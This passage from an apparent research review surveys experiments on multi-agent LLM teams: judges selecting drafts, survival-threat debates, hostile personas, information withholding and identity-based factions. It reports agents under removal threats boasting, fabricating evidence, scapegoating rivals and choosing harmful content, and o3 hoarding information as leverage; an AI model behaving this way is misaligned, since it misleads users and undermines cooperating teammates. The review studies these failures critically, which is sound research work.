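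The selector's skill also depends on whose preferences it is measured against. With two drafts, a judge that picks the better one with probability *p* has a skill of 2*p* − 1. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with the preferences of Reddit users on 2,480 pairs of stories. The best ready-made judge agreed with the users 73% of the time and specially trained ones 78%, which gives skills of 0.46 and 0.56. A skill of 0.46 would be enough to make the diverse team in the example better than copies worth 8, but far too low to justify the fourth agent. These skill figures are probably underestimates, because judges tend to make mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where picking the worse story makes little difference.

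It is harder to pick the draft that experienced writers would prefer. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) found that leading models of the time were barely better than chance on comparisons of writing quality, most of which experts had judged. Their skill was therefore close to zero, and a team that used one as a judge would do little better than picking a draft at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a selector on professional editors' changes to model-written paragraphs. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, a skill of about 0.32.

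Experts disagree too, which is part of the difficulty. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a test in which experts' agreement on story quality was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel in Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment agreed much less on the diverse team's outputs, at 0.095. Sonnet preferred the team's output to the Opus draft 96% of the time, while DeepSeek did so 60% of the time. A draft can therefore be the best for one reader and not for another, and a single value of *s* does not show this difference.

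Model judges also have biases. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reports that a model judge favoured stories written by AI, even though it was not told who wrote them. This bias matters less when every draft comes from a model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found little sign that judges favour the most predictable draft, which would be more worrying. The later stages of training made models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges.

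In a pilot study reported in *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) had one model repeatedly write recipes and keep the ones that another model scored highest. The choice of scoring model affected creativity more than anything else they varied, and extra rounds alone did not help. Recipes were rated more creative when the scoring model was smaller, but a model also gave those final ratings, so the smaller model's scores may only have been closer to that judge's.

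A selector that chooses the same kind of ending every time could also make separate sessions more alike. Nguyen and colleagues' judge had little of this effect when it picked among independent drafts, but those drafts all came from one model. With a team of different models, a judge that favors one model's style could choose that model's draft in nearly every session.

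## A debate that only one agent survives

In the debates and teams described so far, an agent gained nothing when a judge picked its draft. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told every agent that only one participant could win and that losing meant removal from the platform. This gave competing incentives to agents that might otherwise have only disagreed.

### The rules

The procedure is otherwise close to standard debate, though some versions add a judge's comments after each round. Agents get neutral names such as "Agent A" and no personas. Their instructions describe the discussion as a zero-sum game that an agent can win only if an evaluator adopts its proposal. The instructions also make completing the task the agent's first priority. In the basic version, the threat of removal seems to exist only in the prompt, but in a version with peer judges, agents vote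 one another out.

Ma and colleagues describe an agent's reward in each round as a weighted sum:

reward = λ₁ × task goal + λ₂ × competition goal

Both weights lie between 0 and 1, and λ₂ is 0 in standard debate. Suppose a sober essay is worth 0.8 for the task and 0.3 for the competition, while a boastful one is worth 0.6 and 0.9. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, the sober essay scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. If λ₂ rises to 0.5, the boastful one scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95. With λ₁ = 1, the boastful essay scores higher whenever λ₂ is above one third.

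The formula is only a description, since nobody trained the agents on it or set its weights, and the experiment changed only the prompt. If the evaluator always adopts the best essay, both terms of the formula favour the same draft, so competition draws agents away from the task only when they expect something other than quality to win.

The agents worked on three tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, they answered difficult search questions that each had one correct answer. In Researchy Questions, they wrote a research proposal on an open question. In Persuasion, they wrote a short argumentative essay on a social issue, such as whether to allow the sale of cultured meat.

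The small group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The large group was the top ten in August 2025 on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. It included those four models plus GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Only the small group also held a standard debate, so the large group's results have no control.

### Four behaviours, scored by a model

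A model read each proposal and scored four behaviours from 0 to 4:

- Sycophancy is flattery of the judge or of other agents.
- Incendiary tone is language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency. One essay described blocking cultured meat as "a Crime Against Our Future".
- Puffery is inflated praise of one's own ideas that nobody could check. One agent promised free software that would make any application ten times faster.
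- Aggressiveness is belittling opponents. One agent called its rivals' plans "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric".

The over-competition score is the average of the four scores. The essays scored 1.80 for puffery, 1.62 for incendiary tone and 1.17 for aggressiveness, but only 0.13 for sycophancy, which lowered their average to 1.18 on a scale up to 4. Sycophancy was slightly less common than in standard debate, probably because there was no judge to flatter.

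These scores partly count things a good debater or essayist might do. The scoring model's definition of aggressiveness included treating a rival's idea as incomplete or inferior, which is hard to avoid when criticising it. The agent that wrote of "surrender documents" also fairly objected that companies would escape one rival's tax by moving abroad. An urgent tone may suit a persuasive essay. Ma and colleagues report no human ratings to check the model's scores. Still, some changes are too large to blame on a loose definition. On research proposals, puffery rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and aggressiveness from 0.06 to 1.59.

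### Results by task

Accuracy is the share of search responses that contain the correct answer. For the other two tasks, a program extracted the claims in each proposal and searched the web for evidence. A model then rated each claim false (0), partly true (0.5) or true (1), and factuality is the average rating. Topic shift is the share of cases in which an agent's proposals drifted from the assigned topic over the rounds by a statistically detectable amount.

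| | Standard, 4 agents | Survival, 4 agents | Survival and fair judge, 4 agents | Survival, 10 agents | Survival and fair judge, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search questions** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Topic shift | 14.7% | 30.0% | 0% | 58.0% | 5.0% |
| Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| **Research proposals** | | | | | |
| Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
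| Topic shift | 25.4% | 17.5% | 5.4% | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| **Persuasive essays** | | | | | |
| Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Topic shift | 14.7% | 80.7% | 9.1% | 68.0% | 22.1% |
| Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The decline was clearest in the essays, where factuality nearly halved and the agents drifted from the topic in four out of five cases. Research proposals became just as boastful and also lost factuality, but fewer of them drifted, so agents can evidently praise themselves without leaving the topic. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the drift as consistent across tasks.

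Accuracy on search questions fell only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20, and a drop of that size would often happen by chance if the test had 100 questions. Ten agents under the survival prompt were about as accurate as four in standard debate, even though the ten agents' topic shift was 58.0%. The 14.7% topic shift given for standard debate on this task may be a copying error, because it is identical to the figure for essays.

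Ma and colleagues think tasks without a correct answer leave more room for over-competition, because the agents have nothing to converge on. The format may also matter, since an essay gives an agent more opportunity to boast than a short answer such as a name or a date.

Research proposals scored only 0.28 for factuality even in standard debate, which suggests that many of their claims concerned plans or imagined systems that a web search can't confirm. The fall to 0.10 could therefore come partly from grander plans rather than more factual errors. Factuality is also different from creative quality, and nobody measured whether the essays became more persuasive or original.

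The ten-agent groups had lower over-competition scores than the four-agent groups on all three tasks, probably because they included different models. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5, ChatGPT-4o, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were only in the ten-agent groups, behaved relatively mildly. In the four-agent groups, Claude Opus 4 used the most incendiary language, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most.

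After each debate, the researchers also asked every agent to reflect on its conduct, once as if it had won and once as if it had lost. The answers are hard to trust because o3 accepted its removal every time in the small group, but in the large group it named another agent as more deserving of removal 98.7% of the time. Either the categories were switched in one of the tables or the answers depend heavily on the setting.

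### Fair, biased and peer judges

After every round, a fair judge scores the essays and research proposals for comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty, and gives one line of advice about their faults. All the agents see these comments. In the four-agent group, the feedback cut aggressiveness from 1.17 to 0.62 on essays and from 1.59 to 0.18 on research proposals. It also recovered about two fifths of the lost factuality on essays and three fifths on research proposals.

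On search questions, the fair judge made the debate calmer but halved its accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a difficult search needs. The judge's criteria may also have contributed, because it had no answer key and scored answers for clarity and confidence as well as likely accuracy. It could therefore have steered the group toward a clear, confident and wrong answer. The accuracy measure also credits any response that contains the correct answer, so an agent that lists several possibilities can score better than one that narrows its response to a single guess.

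The experiment didn't include a standard debate with a fair judge. Such a judge might make any debate more factual, so the results can't show how much of the judge's benefit came from countering the rivalry.

The biased judge was instructed to favour one agent, encourage it warmly and avoid specific suggestions. Sycophancy rose sharply, especially in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Aggressiveness and incendiary tone still fell, while o3 and Grok 4 boasted slightly more. Agents seem to adapt their tactics to the judge, and flattery makes sense when the judge ignores answer quality.

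With peer judges, each agent named the worst proposal and the group eliminated whoever got the most votes. Averaging the four behaviour scores gives 0.70 for essays and 0.59 for research, almost the same as with a fair judge. Ma and colleagues do not report factuality for these debates. The debates may have stayed calm partly because Claude Opus 4, the most incendiary of the four agents under the basic survival prompt, was eliminated first in every research debate and usually first in essay debates.

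OpenAI's o3 won 57% of essay debates and 52% of research debates, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 31% and 46%. The order of elimination roughly matched the LMArena ranking, which the researchers take as a sign that agents voted mainly on quality. But a match across four models is weak evidence, and the voters may have shared a taste for certain styles.

A model also scored the explanations that agents gave for their votes for signs of tactics. Scores for scapegoating, meaning a vote against a rival for self-protection, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research. Scores for openly wanting to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80 on essays and from 0.09 to 0.97 on research. All these scores are still low on a scale up to 4, although the model could detect only tactics that an agent revealed. The rules may also partly explain the rise. One agent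 is eliminated per round, so only two remain by the third, and each has only one rival to vote against.

### Whether the prompt produced the rivalry

The prompt itself may have produced the rivalry. It never told agents to boast or insult anyone, but it did tell them that they were in a contest with one winner. Models are trained on many stories about such contests and may have imitated them. The prompt also introduced several things at once, including a single winner, an evaluator to impress and removal for the loser, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

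Later work suggests that the threat of removal can change behaviour even without a rival. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026), ten models chose memes to post in a simulated online market. Under high pressure, an agent had to reach a financial target to stay in the market. In runs with a single agent, all ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39.1% to 60.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 29.6% to 44.4%. Sakib and colleagues identify the elimination rule as the main cause, ahead of the reward or threatening language. If the same holds for debates, politer wording would help little if losers still faced removal.

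Choosing a meme is very different from writing an essay with others, but the study is some evidence that bad reactions to such threats aren't limited to models from mid-2025. It also suggests that agents under pressure may misjudge what will succeed. In separate tournaments between agents, those that behaved ethically finished higher overall.

Competition can also make writing less honest even when no one tells the writer to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated readers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and instructed them in the writing prompts to stay truthful.

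Training made the texts somewhat more appealing. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Disinformation in Qwen's posts had the largest relative increase, 188.6%, but rose only from 1.7% to 4.8%.

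These results weaken the objection that dishonesty appears only when a prompt sets up a conflict. They do not show that rivalry causes the dishonesty, since a lone writer trained on readers' approval could change in the same way. The common factor may be the need to please an audience that can't check the facts.

### Competition without removal

Ma and colleagues tested only no competition and an extreme form of it. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested a milder incentive, without the threat of removal, on a task with correct answers. Pairs of agents had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. In competitive debate, each agent argued for an assigned side and tried to win over a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents revised their answers toward agreement. In collaborative debate, they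 supplied evidence the other had missed and conceded points that were correct.

The table gives average F2 scores out of 100 over ten repetitions. F2 penalises missed errors more heavily than false alarms.

| Pair of agents | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
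| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The first two rows differ because the model named first also acts as the judge. Competitive debate scored lower than either model working alone (81.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 77.3 for Llama). Competing agents often invented evidence or overstated their confidence, much like the boastful agents in the survival debates.

Chen, Niu and colleagues explain the risk with a model from game theory. In it, debaters lose nothing by making an argument and care only about the verdict. If both argue equally hard regardless of which side is right, their arguments carry no information about the truth, so a perfectly rational judge ignores them and does no better than without a debate. A judge swayed by confident rhetoric does worse. This is a worst case, and the researchers cite other studies in which competitive debate helped a judge find the truth.

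The comparison also overstates the effect of the incentive. Collaborative agents skipped the debate when their first answers matched, while competitive agents had to argue every time. With the same shortcut, competitive debate scored higher than before but still lower than collaborative debate for every pair. Collaborative debate also had a check that quotations were exact. Assigning sides forces one debater to defend the wrong answer, which the survival prompt did not do. The results are good evidence against using this kind of contest to find errors, but weaker evidence against offering a small prize for the best story.

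Models also differ in how they respond to mild rivalry. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models in a game where they allocated points. Llama 4 Maverick often chose destructive strategies, while Mistral Small 3.2 cooperated consistently. Offering a prize could therefore work well for one team of agents but harm another team's work.

It remains unclear whether competition helps creative work. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents trying to outperform one another may explore more unconventional or riskier solutions. The rival poets used more varied words than the friendly ones, but they had nothing to win. The survival debates don't answer the question either, because the fair judge's novelty scores exist only for debates it took part in, and Ma and colleagues did not compare finished essays across separate sessions. A writer that makes bolder claims to avoid removal might also take bolder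 creative risks, or it might just write every essay in the same alarmed tone.

Survival pressure can also lead agents to cooperate. *The Energy Society* (2026) contrasts the survival debates with a simulated society, built by Dai and colleagues, in which survival incentives and scarce resources led to more cooperative social structures. It also cites work by Tonini and Galke in which competition between groups helped agents keep cooperating. Agents in those simulations could benefit from working together, whereas in the Hunger Game Debate, an agent that improves a rival's essay makes its own removal more likely.

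## Conflict without a prize: hostile personas and agents that withhold help

The threat of removal made debaters boast and belittle one another, but agents can also fail to cooperate when they have nothing to win. In one 2026 study, researchers instructed whole teams to be unkind. In another, agents whose stated goal was to help the group withheld information from one another.

### Hostile, blunt and ordinary teams

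In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested whether an agent's personality affects a team's results or only its tone. They focused on agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits in psychology. Their hostile prompt told every agent in a team that it was very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. An agreeable prompt used the opposite adjectives, and ordinary teams had no assigned personality.

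Words like "unkind" and "harsh" may elicit behaviour beyond low agreeableness, so the researchers also wrote a neutrally worded version. It described each agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus, and more interested in efficiency than in diplomacy.

The teams worked on three kinds of task from *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025):

- In coding, three agents write a small computer game in one shared file. One creates the code, another revises it and the third optimises it.
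- In research, five agents discuss a topic and develop an idea for a study.
- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a product.

Bargaining does set the agents against each other, because every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. But this was true under every prompt, so it can't explain differences between prompts.

For coding and research, the outcome is the number of milestones, or steps of progress, that a model identifies in the team's work. Zhu and colleagues write that a research team can reach one milestone by answering five set questions about its proposal, and another by improving its earlier answers. For bargaining, the outcome is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

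### What hostility changed

A model sorted the agents' messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments, where an acknowledgment accepts something a teammate contributed. The researchers then calculated how much of the conversation was something other than acceptance:

φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) / (all four kinds)

In coding, ordinary GPT-4o teams had a φ of 0.44, so they accepted a teammate's contribution in more than half of what they wrote. Under the hostile prompt, φ rose to 0.93, and disagreements rose from none to 45% of the total. Grok-3 changed in almost the same way. Claude Sonnet 4's φ rose from 0.77 to 0.93, and DeepSeek V3.1's rose from 0.68 to 0.95, though mostly because DeepSeek made more suggestions. The agreeable prompt had much smaller effects, perhaps because training already makes models agreeable.

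The table gives the results in each domain under the ordinary, hostile and neutral prompts, in that order.

| | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | none |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |

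The hostile prompt almost eliminated deals. GPT-4o agents still moved away from their opening offers in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% under the ordinary prompt, but they hardly ever accepted an offer. This is not very surprising, since telling an agent to be selfish and uncooperative is close to telling it not to compromise. The agreeable prompt raised the deal rate to 71% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude.

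In research tasks, GPT-4o teams lost 66% of their milestones, DeepSeek teams 40% and Grok-3 teams 30%, while Claude teams lost none. In coding tasks, only the Grok-3 teams' loss was statistically significant.

### Whether code shields a team from its own quarrels

Keluskar and colleagues explain the difference between coding and research by the form of the output. A program has to follow the rules of its language and meet a specification, which limits what the team can produce however its members talk to one another. The researchers call this protective effect "artifact-mediated buffering". A research idea has no such constraints, so the agents have to agree on a direction through discussion, and hostile agents rarely accept one another's proposals.

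The results support the idea less clearly than the significance tests suggest, though it is plausible. Three of the four models also completed fewer coding milestones, by 14% (GPT-4o), 23% (Grok-3) and 27% (DeepSeek). DeepSeek's drop would be 18% using the lower starting score in another of the paper's tables. With only five coding tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real effect. In a side test of other traits, DeepSeek teams with low openness completed 5.7 coding milestones instead of 10.7, and even that difference was not significant.

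Grok-3 lost nearly as much in coding as in research, and Claude lost nothing in either. The contrast between the domains therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o and, less clearly, from DeepSeek. Ratings of code quality did not fall significantly, but they had little room to fall, since ordinary GPT-4o teams already scored 1.00 on a 1-to-5 scale.

The division of labour could also explain why coding held up better. Each coding agent had its own job and could do it without agreeing with anyone, whereas the five research agents had to settle on one idea. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each research agent its own part of the proposal, or by asking coding agents to agree on a design before writing anything.

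Code offers limited protection, because a valid program can still do the wrong thing. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) gave emotions and personality traits to teams of a planner, an implementer and a reviewer, then ran their programs against hidden tests. Anger lowered the odds of solving a problem by 21% compared with happiness, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 44%. The best emotion and personality profile beat the worst by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model, although comparing the extremes of 54 profiles exaggerates the gap. The study used small open models and did not vary agreeableness, so it does not directly test the hostile prompt.

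Agents can also break shared code without hostility. When Khatua and Zhu let pairs of coding agents send messages, their edits clashed less often, but the pairs were no more likely to produce a working program. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

### How much the adjectives mattered

The neutral wording removed nearly all the open disagreement. In coding, GPT-4o and Grok-3 agents stopped disagreeing, and Grok-3's φ fell back to its usual 0.44. Most of the uniform change in tone therefore came from the loaded adjectives. The adjectives also inflated the effect on bargaining, where GPT-4o agents reached a deal 16% of the time under the neutral prompt, compared with 1% under the loaded one.

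In research tasks, replacing the hostile prompt with the neutral one recovered 77% of the milestones that GPT-4o had lost, but only 11% of Grok-3's loss and 7% of DeepSeek's. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that personality itself still has an effect in some models. That conclusion holds only if the neutral prompt describes the same trait in milder words, which is doubtful because an agent can be sceptical of consensus without being selfish. In coding tasks, DeepSeek and Claude completed fewer milestones with the neutral prompt than with the hostile one.

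The shortage of acknowledgments seems to explain GPT-4o's loss in research better than insults do, because a team whose members never accept a proposal can't build on one. In the coding discussions, 43% of hostile Claude agents' statements contained hostile language, and one agent called its teammate an "incompetent fool", yet Claude teams lost no milestones in either domain. GPT-4o agents used no hostile language in coding, only curt remarks such as doubting that a teammate's code met the project's standards, but they lost the most in research.

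Hostile language can still prolong debates between agents. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of agents debate until one convinced the other. Moderately toxic behaviour lengthened debates by 25% with the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Heavy toxicity lengthened them by 74% with GPT-OSS 120B and 143% with Mistral 24B. They also report that the toxic debater won more often than its opponent, but they did not measure the quality of the arguments.

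### One hostile member

A single dissenter might be more useful than a hostile team if it kept the others from agreeing too early. Keluskar and colleagues ran a pilot in which only one agent on a team was hostile. Ordinary GPT-4o research teams completed 10.5 milestones. Teams with one hostile agent completed 9.7 when that agent came first in the team's order, 4.2 when it came second and 7.6 when it came third.

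Teams with one hostile agent did worse than ordinary teams in all 18 combinations of model, task and position that the researchers tried, though in 13 of them the lone hostile agent did less damage than a fully hostile team. The researchers recommend giving the role of critic to the first agent and write that such a team can match or slightly exceed an ordinary one, but their figures don't show this. With DeepSeek, the first position wasn't the least harmful.

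### A game in which helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of one model, none assigned a difficult personality, play employees of a company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as departmental budgets and sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces.

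A public directory lists who holds which pieces. On its turn, an agent can request as many pieces as it wants, send copies of its own pieces and submit finished tasks, all without penalty. An agent keeps any piece it sends.

Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. If *Rᵢ* is the revenue of agent *i*, the group's goal is to maximise

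W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Sending another agent a piece it is missing can increase *W* and leaves the sender's own *R* unchanged. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore always send the piece, and even a selfish agent gains nothing by withholding it.

The best strategy is to request every missing piece from everyone who holds it, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program following this strategy finished 204, which Yadav and colleagues use as the optimum.

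OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%. Across all eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance (a correlation of 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. o3 also did badly in games with 30 rounds (25% of the optimum) and games with 20 agents (18%).

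### Unwilling or unable

A team can score badly because its agents refuse to share information or because they are bad at asking for it and using it. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to tell these causes apart.

1. In the first version, a program requests every missing piece from everyone who holds it. The agents only have to answer requests and submit tasks, so a failure to ask can't explain a low score.
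2. In the second, a program answers every request truthfully. The agents only have to ask and submit, so a refusal to share can't explain a low score.

The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the optimum.

| | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
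| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared information when asked but were poor at requesting it. Their output nearly tripled when a program made the requests, and did not improve when a program answered them. By contrast, o3 agents could request information and use it almost perfectly, but their teams did badly whenever the agents had to answer one another's requests.

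The agents' private reasoning supports this reading of o3. A search found phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece would make "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for.

Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but this is less convincing. With nothing automated, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained phrases of this kind. When the program made the requests for it, its output fell from 50% to 17%, and GPT-5-mini's output halved. A stubborn agent should do no worse when it receives more requests for help, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini.

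Withholding does not fully explain even o3's failure. It answered more requests than GPT-5-mini (60% compared with 45%) but finished fewer than half as many tasks. One reason is that o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all the pieces. It submitted all such tasks when a program answered the requests, so it was able to submit them, and the bargaining may have interfered.

### Three remedies

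The game had no prize, but it did have a scoreboard. Every agent saw a list of what each colleague had earned, with its own total marked. Hiding this list was one of three remedies that Yadav and colleagues tried:

- The explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- The sharing bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, or 10% of the value of a task.
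- Limited visibility hid colleagues' revenue. It also removed public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.

The results below are again percentages of the optimum.

| | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
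| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |

The bonus almost tripled o3's output, and the protocol roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's. Limited visibility worked best for o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. The researchers suggest that strong cooperators use public information to coordinate. But Claude's results varied a lot between runs, so the drop could be due to chance. Limited visibility also removed three things at once, so its benefits don't prove that the scoreboard caused rivalry.

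According to Yadav and colleagues, protocols help models that are unable to do the job, while bonuses help those that are unwilling. The results for o3 fit this account, but GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also consider unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol tells agents to send information on request, so it may work on unwilling agents by turning a vague call to cooperate into a specific duty. The protocol is also the safest of the three remedies to try first, because average output rose for all eight models.

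Even with the bonus, o3 reached only half the optimum. It reached 95% when a program shared the information automatically, so a designer who can automate sharing may not need to persuade the agents to share it.

### Newer models give in

The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It also separated teamwork from competence by scoring each model only on tasks it could solve alone. In each test, a scripted teammate caused a problem.

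In one group of tests, a teammate had a decisive fact but didn't realise it mattered, so the model had to ask for it. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, compared with 30% for open-weight models. In another group, a colleague needed help that nobody had asked the model to give. Across all 18 models, only 12% of the failures came after the model had noticed the need. Most failures to help were therefore oversights, unlike o3's bargaining.

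When a teammate was difficult, the leading models tended to give in. In one task, two groups of campers divided food, water and firewood, and the aim was to find the split with the highest combined value. The leading models found the best split in 84% of negotiations with a normal teammate, but only 14% with one that pressed for its own plan and threatened to leave. They usually asked what the teammate needed, then accepted its weaker offer. Their deals were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average. The models gave in more often when they reasoned more. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 90% of the time at its default setting and 96% at high effort.

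These results also limit what the game can show about ability. Wu and colleagues found that models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points, but the leading models were much better teammates overall than the open-weight ones.

### What this means for writing teams

None of these experiments measured originality or diversity. A research team can reach many milestones with a dull idea, so the results show that hostility can slow progress on an open-ended task, but not that it makes the final idea less creative. Hostile personas are still an unpromising way to get useful dissent, because in the problem-solving teams that people judged, even ordinary personas made ideas less novel without making them more creative overall.

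If the form of the output does matter, fiction should be more vulnerable than code. A program often fails when two of its parts contradict each other, but a story can be finished even if a character who drowns in chapter three is alive in chapter four. A shared outline with fixed facts might give fiction some of the same protection, but it might also remove the disagreement that made the drafts interesting. Nobody has tested either effect.

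Sharing is easier to carry over to story writing. If one agent has the keeper's biography and another has the plot, a rule to send notes on request adds almost no work and is likely to help. A bonus for sharing would be riskier. The game could check whether a piece of information was true and useful, and it ignored duplicates. A story has no such test for a useful suggestion, so agents rewarded for each one might send their co-authors far too many.

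## Factions that form around a name tag

The agents in the sharing game all ran on the same model, so nothing marked them as belonging to different sides. Many systems now mix models from several providers, and an agent's name or message header can show the others which model it runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this information alone can split a group.

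They put 9, 12 or 25 agents into games with a common goal. The agents came from three to five families of small open-weight models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). The whole group succeeded or failed together, no agent had a persona or a reward of its own, and the scoring did not favour agents that sided with their own family. In this respect the groups differ from coalitions that agents choose for gain. The researchers varied only what the agents read about one another:

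- With no labels, agents saw only names such as "agent_3".
- With true labels, they also saw every agent's model family, including their own.
- With shuffled labels, every agent had the wrong family name, both in its own instructions and in the list its peers saw.
- With colour labels, words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names.

### Two games about agreeing

In Leader Election, each agent votes every round for an agent to represent the group, and it may vote for itself. To win, a candidate needs at least three quarters of the votes (seven out of nine) within 20 rounds.

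In Exclusion, each agent votes every round for a peer to remove. A removal requires about two thirds of the votes, and the group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time. A group of nine agents, three from each of three families, has to shrink to three agents.

The agents can choose any leader and any order of removals, as long as they agree. After voting, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice, which read them in the next round.

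### From votes to a graph

Del Giudice and colleagues turn each game into an agreement graph, in which an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* shows how often *j* went along with *i*:

weight (*i* → *j*) = rounds in which *j* next voted as *i* had / rounds in which *i* wrote to *j*

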